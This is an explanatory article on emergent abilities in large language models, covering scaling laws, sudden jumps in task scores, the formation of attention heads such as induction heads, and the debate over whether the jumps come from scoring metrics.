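# Emergent abilities in large language models: sudden changes in capabilities and in components

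## Scaling curves, attention heads and two kinds of emergence

Emergent abilities are skills that large language models have and smaller models of the same family lack, and that appear over a narrow range of model sizes. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its predictions improve predictably as its developers make it bigger and train it on more text. Scores on particular tasks, however, can stay at the level of guesswork while the models grow tenfold or a hundredfold, and then climb steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of this jump happens in the models and how much comes from the way people score them. Other researchers have looked inside the models and found that small components also change abruptly, especially attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Such a component can take on a specialised job within a few per cent of a training run.

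### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this number over a large body of text, measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

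The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, computes the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers measure the computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs.

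The formula can be used to check which quantities change along a published curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, and 2.3 × 10²² for the 13-billion-parameter version. Dividing each figure by 6N gives about 300 billion tokens. Since both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used about 13 times the compute only because it had about 13 times the parameters.

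Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two are not holding it back. For model size the fit was L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95; a thousandfold increase brings it down to about 0.59 of what it was. Formulas of this kind are scaling laws. A common later version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, adds a floor that no amount of scale removes:

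L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope −α. The slope differs from one experimental regime to another, so the same text treats the law as a local empirical fit, not a theorem. The regularity also does not depend on anything special to language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws for small models that learned to predict random walks on a random graph, data with no power law in it.

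### From loss to task scores

People use language models for tasks such as translation, question answering and addition, but a smooth formula for average loss does not directly predict when a model will be able to do them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested such skills by few-shot prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, adds a new problem and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters do not change. A test with a single example is called one-shot, and a test with only an instruction is called zero-shot.

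A score is meaningful only when compared with chance level, the score that guessing would earn. Chance level is 25% on a test with four options per question, but practically zero on a sum where the model has to write out the answer, especially under exact match, a metric that scores an answer 1 if all of it is right and 0 otherwise.

In *capability-level emergence*, a task score stays near chance and then rises sharply as models grow or train longer. Three-digit addition is the standard example. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues show that GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at 13 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues measured 80.2% on three-digit addition for the 175-billion-parameter model.

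The size at which an ability emerges depends on the model family and how its developers trained it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models do sums, reports scores of 100% on simple addition for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 99% for OLMo 2, an openly documented model with 7 billion. Both are smaller than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model at which the climb began. Wei and colleagues had already noted that better training data could bring out an ability at a smaller size.

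### Layers and heads

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in its input and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how attention heads in each layer mostly carry information from one position in the text to another, while a second component, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately. Because every part adds its output to a shared running total, researchers can isolate what one part contributed.

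A head works by comparison. From the token at position t it computes a short list of numbers, the query q_t, and from each token s up to and including t it computes another, the key k_s. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets:

a(t, s) = exp(q_t·k_s/√d) / Σ_u exp(q_t·k_u/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens available to the head, so the weights add up to 1. A head attends to a token when that token's weight is large. The head then takes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds it to the running total at position t. The smallest model in the GPT-3 paper has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and the largest has 9,216 (96 layers of 96).

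No one assigns functions to these heads. Heads in the same layer have the same design and initially differ only in their random parameters, yet many of them develop a specific function during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, the induction head. After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the word that followed the earlier "cat", and raises its probability as the next word. It does the same with repeated strings of random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, these heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for a large model is the first one or two per cent of the run. This is *component-level emergence*, in which an identifiable part of a model takes on a specialised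 function over a short range of training or data.

### Three horizontal axes

Both definitions involve a sharp rise, and much confusion comes from not stating what the rise is plotted against. The literature uses three horizontal axes.

Each point on a plot against model scale, such as GPT-3's addition curve, is a separate, finished model. Wei and colleagues mostly plot performance against training compute and put the plots against parameters in an appendix. Within one family, the two kinds of plot have similar shapes because developers usually increase compute and parameters together. Across families, the two may not rise together. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used similar compute.

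Each point on a plot against training time shows the same model at a different moment. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test them later. They can also repeat the run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial parameters and often the order of the data. Pythia, a public collection of models made for such studies, includes both checkpoints and runs with different seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints for each run. In one of their tests, the prompt gives a series of numbers ending in 9, then repeats it but stops at 8, so the right answer is 9. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stays very low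 and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varies widely between seeds. Larger models succeed earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did. Averaging the ten runs for a given size would turn the jumps into a gradual rise, so a smooth average is weak evidence that any single run improved smoothly.

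The third axis is the amount of data, which is easy to confuse with training time because the two grow together in ordinary pretraining, the long first stage on general text, where a model is typically trained on each passage once. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two. They trained small versions of BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words, on fixed sets of text of different sizes, and kept the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on text held back from training. Each point on their plot therefore represents the best checkpoint from training on a given amount of text. Heads that attend to a word's grammatical neighbours appeared sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes. The experiment examines how much text is needed for such heads to form, whereas a series of checkpoints from one run shows when they form during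 training.

The same measurement can change abruptly during training but barely vary with model size. Olsson and colleagues tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, as a rough gauge of how well it uses earlier text. During training, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats before induction heads formed to about 0.4 nats afterwards. Every model they trained with more than one layer ended up at about the same 0.4 nats, so the curve is nearly flat when plotted against model size.

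Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found something similar for timing. The number of tokens a model needed before induction heads formed depended on batch size and passage length, but did not differ significantly with model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues, however, found that larger models learn earlier. Part of this disagreement may arise because the two groups timed different events. Aoyama and colleagues timed when a head's attention to the right earlier token began to climb, while Baherwani and colleagues timed when the model's top answer to one particular prompt became correct. Baherwani and colleagues also studied smaller models, since the smallest Pythia models are below the range that Aoyama and colleagues tested. Still, Baherwani and colleagues report that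 larger models also acquire the relevant attention patterns earlier, so some disagreement remains.

Writers apply the phrase "phase transition" to jumps on all three axes. Wei and colleagues and Barez and colleagues use it loosely for any abrupt qualitative change. The strict definition is a non-analytic change, such as a kink or a break, in a system's large-scale quantities at a critical value, in the limit of infinite size.

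### "More Is Different"

The strict sense comes from physics, and so, indirectly, does the talk of emergence. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large collections of particles behave in ways no one would extrapolate from a few particles, and that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear." One of his examples compares molecules that all obey the same laws. Ammonia, a small pyramid-shaped molecule, turns inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does, so it keeps its handedness. Anderson added that phase transitions become mathematically sharp only as the number of particles goes to infinity.

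The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt brought the idea to machine learning, first in Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) and then more fully on a blog. In the post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt paraphrased Anderson as saying that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether gradual or sudden, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. The post's examples included both changes with model size and changes during training. GPT-3's translation quality score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. In grokking, a small network solves its training problems perfectly after 1,000 steps but fails nearly all new ones, and begins to solve those only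 after about 100,000 steps.

Wei and colleagues took their general definition from Steinhardt and narrowed it to abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Most people in the field have since come to use the word for abilities that also appear suddenly. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this is quite different from the older usage in the study of complex systems, where a property is emergent if it is hard to foresee from the parts. In that sense everything a neural network can do is emergent, since its designers specify only a simple structure and a training procedure.

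Two bodies of work use the word "emergence". One plots task scores, mostly across finished models of different sizes, and the other scores individual attention heads, mostly across the checkpoints of a few training runs. A model may gain an ability suddenly even when the mechanism behind it forms gradually. In grokking, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the circuit that solves new problems grows gradually while the test score is still flat, and the score jumps only once that circuit has displaced the memorised answers. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether the formation of heads explains the jumps in language models, and whether the tools for studying abilities, such as scaling curves, thresholds and repeated seeds, work equally well on components.

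## The case that abilities appear abruptly with scale

A developer planning a model with ten times the compute can forecast its loss quite accurately, but not which tasks it will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* and explained how it can happen. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it, so a model's performance on that task can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

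Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Read literally, this definition would also cover an ability that improves gradually with scale. The claim that abilities appear abruptly also depends on the curve they describe, in which performance stays near chance and then rises steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reject this claim in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, but their names for its two parts are useful. *Sharpness* means that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once. *Unpredictability* means that no one could have foreseen the scale at which this would happen.

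A sharp rise isn't necessarily unpredictable, since a score could in principle rise steeply at a size that everybody had forecast. Wei and colleagues call emergent abilities unpredictable because scores stay flat before the rise, so extrapolating from smaller models predicts no improvement. Wei adds a looser sense of the word in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Developers train these models only to predict text, and no one has tested them on every possible task, so no one has a full list of the abilities that have already emerged. Wei expects more to emerge with further scaling. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, after being absent from every small model that a developer had checked.

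### The recorded jumps

The evidence comes from models finished between 2020 and 2022, and later models have since passed these scores. Ganguli and colleagues report GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters gets less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version gets 8% and the 175-billion version gets 80%. The usual threshold for this ability, 13 billion parameters or about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, therefore marks where scores first rise clearly above zero, although a model of that size still gets most sums wrong.

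Wei and colleagues collected thresholds of this kind from many earlier papers. The table shows some of them, and the next smaller model they list from the same family (B stands for billion parameters). LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history and law.

| Task | Family | First model above chance | Training FLOPs | Next smaller model | Size ratio |
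|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B | 1.9 |
| Three-digit sums and two-digit multiplication | LaMDA | 68B | about 10²³ | 29B | 2.3 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 13 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4B | 5 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 13 |
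| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 39 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 10 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 39 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B | 9 |

The task in the last row, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was GPT-3's design, since it reads only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also stayed at chance. Then PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters after failing to do so at 62 billion, so the change in design turned out to be unnecessary. People who hold this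 position conclude that a flat curve, even one that extends to the largest existing model, is weak evidence about what the next model will do.

### How few models lie on each curve

The last two columns of the table are a reason for caution. GPT-3 comes in eight sizes and LaMDA in thirteen, but Gopher and Chinchilla have only four each and PaLM has three. Gopher's MMLU curve has points at 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the three smaller models score below 30%, where chance is 25%, and the largest scores 60%. The score therefore rises by a few points at most over the seventeenfold increase from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and by at least 30 points over the thirty-ninefold increase to 280 billion, so the curve does bend upwards. But no one trained a Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters,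 and the published points are equally consistent with a sudden jump at 100 billion and a steady climb that began just above 7 billion.

The arithmetic curves are better evidence of abrupt change. GPT-3's score rises from near zero between two models that differ in size by a factor of less than two, and LaMDA's does so within a factor of about 2.3. Wei accepts that a denser series of models might well show smooth rises instead of jumps, but holds that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part of the curve. He therefore keeps the claim that the abilities are unpredictable but partly concedes the claim that they appear sharply.

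Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* counts 51 abilities from MMLU alone, one for each subject in which the large models rose above chance. All 51 come from one exam with one format and were tested on the same few models, so they are much weaker evidence than 51 unrelated tasks would be. The gains did differ by subject, though. From the 7-billion-parameter models to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

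### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues extend the definition from tasks to techniques. A way of prompting or training a model counts as emergent if it has no effect or does harm until the model is large enough. Their main example is chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes examples worked out step by step and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On grade-school mathematics problems, small LaMDA models did worse this way than when they answered directly. The method beat direct answering only at about 10²³ FLOPs, with the 68-billion-parameter model. (Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and Bommasani's summary for general readers, puts the crossover at 10²², but training the 68-billion model took 1.2 × 10²³.) Wei suspects that small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning, so the steps they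 write make their answers worse.

In its first large test, instruction tuning, or further training a finished model on tasks phrased as instructions, also helped only at large scale. It lowered scores in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only in models with roughly 100 billion. Some thresholds are lower, and teaching LaMDA to write out its working for eight-digit addition already helped at 40 million parameters.

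These cases compare two ways of using the same model, and one method overtakes the other as the model gets larger. A test that was too hard for small models would hold down both scores, so something about what the model can use has changed with size.

### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues do not treat the threshold for an ability as fixed, and their data support this. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model used almost exactly the same training compute, 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but only GPT-3 had begun to do three-digit arithmetic. LaMDA was larger, but it was trained on 132 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

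On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA stayed near it, even though PaLM had used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training text, with more code and more languages, and from processing numbers digit by digit. PaLM 62B was also trained on more text than either of the other models. No one has trained the series of models needed to separate these causes, because it would cost too much.

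Once an ability is known, researchers also tend to find ways to get it from smaller models. Soon after instruction tuning had seemed to need a model of 68 billion parameters, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Kim's *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task* describes a similar case, a test of sports knowledge in which the model must judge whether a sentence such as "Tom Brady made a layup in the NBA Final" is plausible. (It isn't, since Brady played American football.) The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model did little better than guessing when it had to answer at once, but reached human level with chain-of-thought prompting. It evidently already contained the relevant knowledge, but answering directly required a larger model. A test that used only direct answers would therefore have overestimated the scale needed for the knowledge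 itself.

Proponents of this view make fairly modest claims about specific thresholds. The threshold of 13 billion parameters for addition applies to the GPT-3 family under a particular prompt, not to addition in general.

### BIG-bench

Most of the examples outside MMLU come from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a collection of tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. According to their abstract, as quoted by Kim, it had 204 tasks from 442 authors at 132 institutions, and they looked for problems they believed were beyond the models of the day. Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models and several families of Google models, in sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, and had human raters do the same tasks.

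Averaged over many tasks, performance improved slowly and evenly as models grew. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that one family of Google models scored nearly 33% on multiple-choice tasks with a few million parameters and about 42% with more than a hundred billion. Individual tasks behaved differently. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) describes one in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced babble about "a man who is a man", those of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the models could choose from a list of answers instead, the improvement was more gradual.

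To pick out such cases without relying on the eye, Srivastava and colleagues defined two numbers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them. List the scores in order of model size and take the steps from each score to the next. Let R be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

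breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

One huge step raises the mean of the squared steps much more than their median. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.70. The range is 0.45. The steps are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.43, and their squares are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.1849. The median is halfway between the two middle squares, at 0.00025, and its root is about 0.016. Breakthroughness is 0.45/0.016, or about 28. The last step makes the mean of the squares far larger, so linearity is only about 2.1.

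If the five scores are instead 0.25, 0.36, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.70, the range is still 0.45, but the steps are 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12. The square root of the median squared step is 0.11, so breakthroughness is about 4. Linearity is also about 4.

The measure has weaknesses that matter for short curves. A perfectly even climb gets a breakthroughness equal to its number of steps, so values can't be compared between families with different numbers of models. Three models give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. Breakthroughness then equals linearity and can never exceed 2, so the measure could not detect a breakthrough in the three PaLM models alone, however large the jump.

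Noise near chance also has a large effect on breakthroughness. If the first four scores in the example had been 0.25, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.27, which is ordinary variation on a small test, breakthroughness would drop from 28 to 13 with the final score unchanged. The measure has no natural cut-off either. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100, and argue that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. They give the example of scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which look like a jump but have a breakthroughness of 8.5.

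### Which tasks jump

Wei and colleagues went back to judging by eye, and two of them labelled 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at the curves. They labelled 58 tasks as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent, and 45 as flat, with no model better than chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups. By their count, nearly a third of the benchmark is emergent, whereas Quanta Magazine puts the share of tasks with breakthroughs at about 5%. The label depends on who applies it and how. For example, Berti and colleagues name identifying chemical elements as a task with high breakthroughness, while Wei and colleagues list it as smooth.

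Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. The evidence for the 42 mixes model families, because the models that scored near chance include some from other developers or trained on other data. The 42 also include all 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat larger models from other families. Neither parameter count nor compute explains PaLM's advantage over GPT-3 on those 14. The 25 tasks are therefore cleaner evidence for an effect of scale.

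Srivastava and colleagues observed that tasks on which models improve gradually mostly draw on knowledge or memory, while tasks on which they improve suddenly often have several steps or parts, or use "brittle metrics", scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. Critics have since built on the point about metrics to argue that the metric produces the jumps. Wei replies that a nearly right sum is of no use to anyone.

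The hand labels support the pattern only weakly. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by topic and found no clear trend. Analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had rather low shares, which surprised them because the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic. Performance on tasks tagged as multi-step was often flat. This need not contradict Srivastava and colleagues, since performance may jump later on tasks where no model has yet succeeded. Wei and colleagues name the flat tasks as prime candidates for future emergence.

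### Checkmate in one

One of the flat tasks shows what can happen while a score stays the same. The model reads a chess game as a list of moves and has to supply the move that gives checkmate. *BIG-Bench Checkmate In One Move (Images)*, an adaptation with pictures, reports that the original collection has 3,500 games. According to the task description, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the task involves keeping track of the board, working out the rules well enough to avoid illegal moves, and connecting moves that are far apart in the text. In the sample game, Black has to give checkmate after White's 37th move.

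Wei and colleagues list this task as flat but another BIG-bench task, tracking the state of a chess game, as smoothly improving. Larger models were better at following a game but still couldn't deliver checkmate.

Extra chess training did not help much either. For *Galactica* (2022), a language model for science, the developers added 19,426 chess games to the training text and drew the board after each move. Accuracy on the mating positions rose unevenly with model size, from 0.54% at 125 million parameters to 3.03% at 120 billion. The developers reported this as the best result of any large language model. A middlegame position typically allows 30 to 40 legal moves, so choosing one at random would do about as well. Chess accuracy in these models therefore resembles the flat part of an emergence curve, without the jump. The results support the weaker claim that a score near zero can hide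 progress in the skills that the task needs.

Wei and colleagues admit that there were few compelling explanations for why the whole would lag so far behind its parts. One guess is that a problem with a certain number of sequential steps needs a model with at least a proportional number of layers, and another is that questions about facts need enough parameters to store the facts. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) offers an argument that does not depend on such limits. A chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, so the chance of completing it stays low for a long time and then rises much faster than the chance of getting any one step right. In a made-up test, one could measure the steps separately and predict the rise, but for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable pieces until someone has solved it. Even a developer who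 can forecast a planned model's loss exactly may therefore be unable to say which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

Wei draws a stronger contrast, saying that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model with half the compute. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition fit this claim at low scores, where doubling the compute raised the score from under 1% to 8%. They fit less well at higher scores, because a developer who had seen the 8% would have had good reason to expect a higher score from the next model, though perhaps not 80%.

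## The case that the jumps come from the metric

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rises from 8% to 80% between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues showed how a score can jump like this without any abrupt change in the models. When they scored the same answers from a family of models by different rules, an ability that seemed to appear suddenly under one rule improved steadily under another. They attribute most of the effect to the scoring rule and the rest to tests with too few questions to detect the rare successes of small models.

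### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only for illustration, and any smooth decline would serve. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability p of the correct token follows directly:

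p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

As N grows, p climbs smoothly towards 1. Now let the correct answer be L tokens long and let the metric be exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its success on one token is independent of its success on the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance, a more forgiving metric, counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Without additions and deletions, its expected value is L(1 − p), which is linear in p. The two metrics compare as follows for an answer of five tokens.

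| Loss per token (nats) | p | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The model makes one fewer mistake per answer on average from the first row to the second, and again from the second to the third, but exact match gains 14 points in the first step and 42 in the second. The effect disappears with one-token answers, because exact match is then p¹, which equals p.

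The step from p to p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and equally likely. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that errors are not independent, and in an appendix that a model's error rate varies from token to token. They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones. But if a model either carries digits correctly throughout a sum or fails throughout, so that it gets all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact match equals p and rises no more sharply than per-token accuracy. To the extent that real mistakes cluster like this, the formula exaggerates the jump that the metric can create.

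Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, since the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score rises from 0 to 1 when the model's probability for the correct option moves from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same model size. The metric doesn't cause them to do so, so the argument is weaker for multiple choice than for long answers.

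### A rough check on GPT-3

If an exact-match score is p^L, then −ln(score) is L times the loss per token, so it should also fall as a power law, whatever L is. The published addition scores allow a test of this. Berti and colleagues give a score of 1% for the version with about 6 billion parameters, and the larger two score 8% and 80%, so the values of −ln(score) are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. If the smallest model has 6.7 billion parameters, the exponent is about −0.91 between the first two models and −0.93 between the last two. A single smooth power law therefore runs close to all three points, and explaining the best-known jump in the literature does not require a break in the loss over this range.

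The same arithmetic also shows that the derivation relies on an extra assumption, that the loss on a single task falls as smoothly as the average over all text. An exponent of 0.9 is about twelve times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for average loss on text, so nobody could have predicted it from the general scaling law. The steep law also cannot hold for the smaller models. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, it would give fewer than one correct sum in 30,000, which is much worse than picking a plausible total at random. The loss on addition presumably flattens out near the level of guessing somewhere below 6.7 billion parameters, and the choice of metric would not explain that bend in the loss. This is only a consistency check, because there are just three scores and they are rounded.

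### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had to test the idea on actual outputs. In March 2023 OpenAI gave the public access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually from one model to the next. Edit distance also rose roughly in proportion to answer length, as the derivation predicts.

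Next they made the tests larger. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems. With many more problems, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. So at least some of the zeros on the flat part of the curve were really small positive success rates. This is their most useful finding for anyone who monitors small models, because a score of zero may reflect the size of the test.

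Berti and colleagues accept little of this. They point out that the plot of the larger tests has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues call the match with their formula "qualitative" and give no error bounds. Both criticisms are fair. The larger tests show that small models have some ability, but the final climb is still steep, and the formula has to account for it. The experiment's data are also sparse, a flaw that critics find in the original curves. With only four points and a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest models, the data cannot distinguish a smooth curve from one with a step inside that gap.

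Another objection, from Berti and colleagues, is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7000, but its edit distance is only 1 because one digit is wrong. The objection is correct, but Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to count wrong tokens, and they need to show only that this count falls steadily while exact match jumps. The example is evidence against the stronger claim that gradual progress in edit distance means gradual progress in understanding addition.

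### Evidence from other models and from vision

Outsiders could not query most of the other models with reported jumps at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable metric. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics ever gave a curve with high breakthroughness. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

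The 92% figure is less telling than it looks. If most BIG-bench tasks use one of those two metrics anyway, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause, and the percentage alone does not say how common they are. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics, so the absence of jumps under the others is informative. They add a warning about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will look like jumps by luck alone. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but the product of their own figures is 88,000.)

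BIG-bench included the LaMDA models' outputs, which allowed a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and argue that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not show a jump under the original metric either.

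In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by changing the metric. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they then defined a new score, the share of pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct pictures appeared suddenly. They got similar curves by giving transformers credit only for classifying every handwritten character in a sequence correctly, and by requiring an older type of image network to read up to five digits without a mistake. In these cases the smooth quantity is known, and the jump comes from the way the score is defined.

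### What Wei and colleagues had already found

Srivastava and colleagues had already suggested, when they introduced BIG-bench, that a harsh metric might hide gradual progress. Wei and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on six tasks where LaMDA showed a jump. They checked whether the cross-entropy loss fell while the score was still at chance, which would mean that the small models were improving in a way the score missed. The loss fell on all six tasks, even among models with fewer than about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were close to chance.

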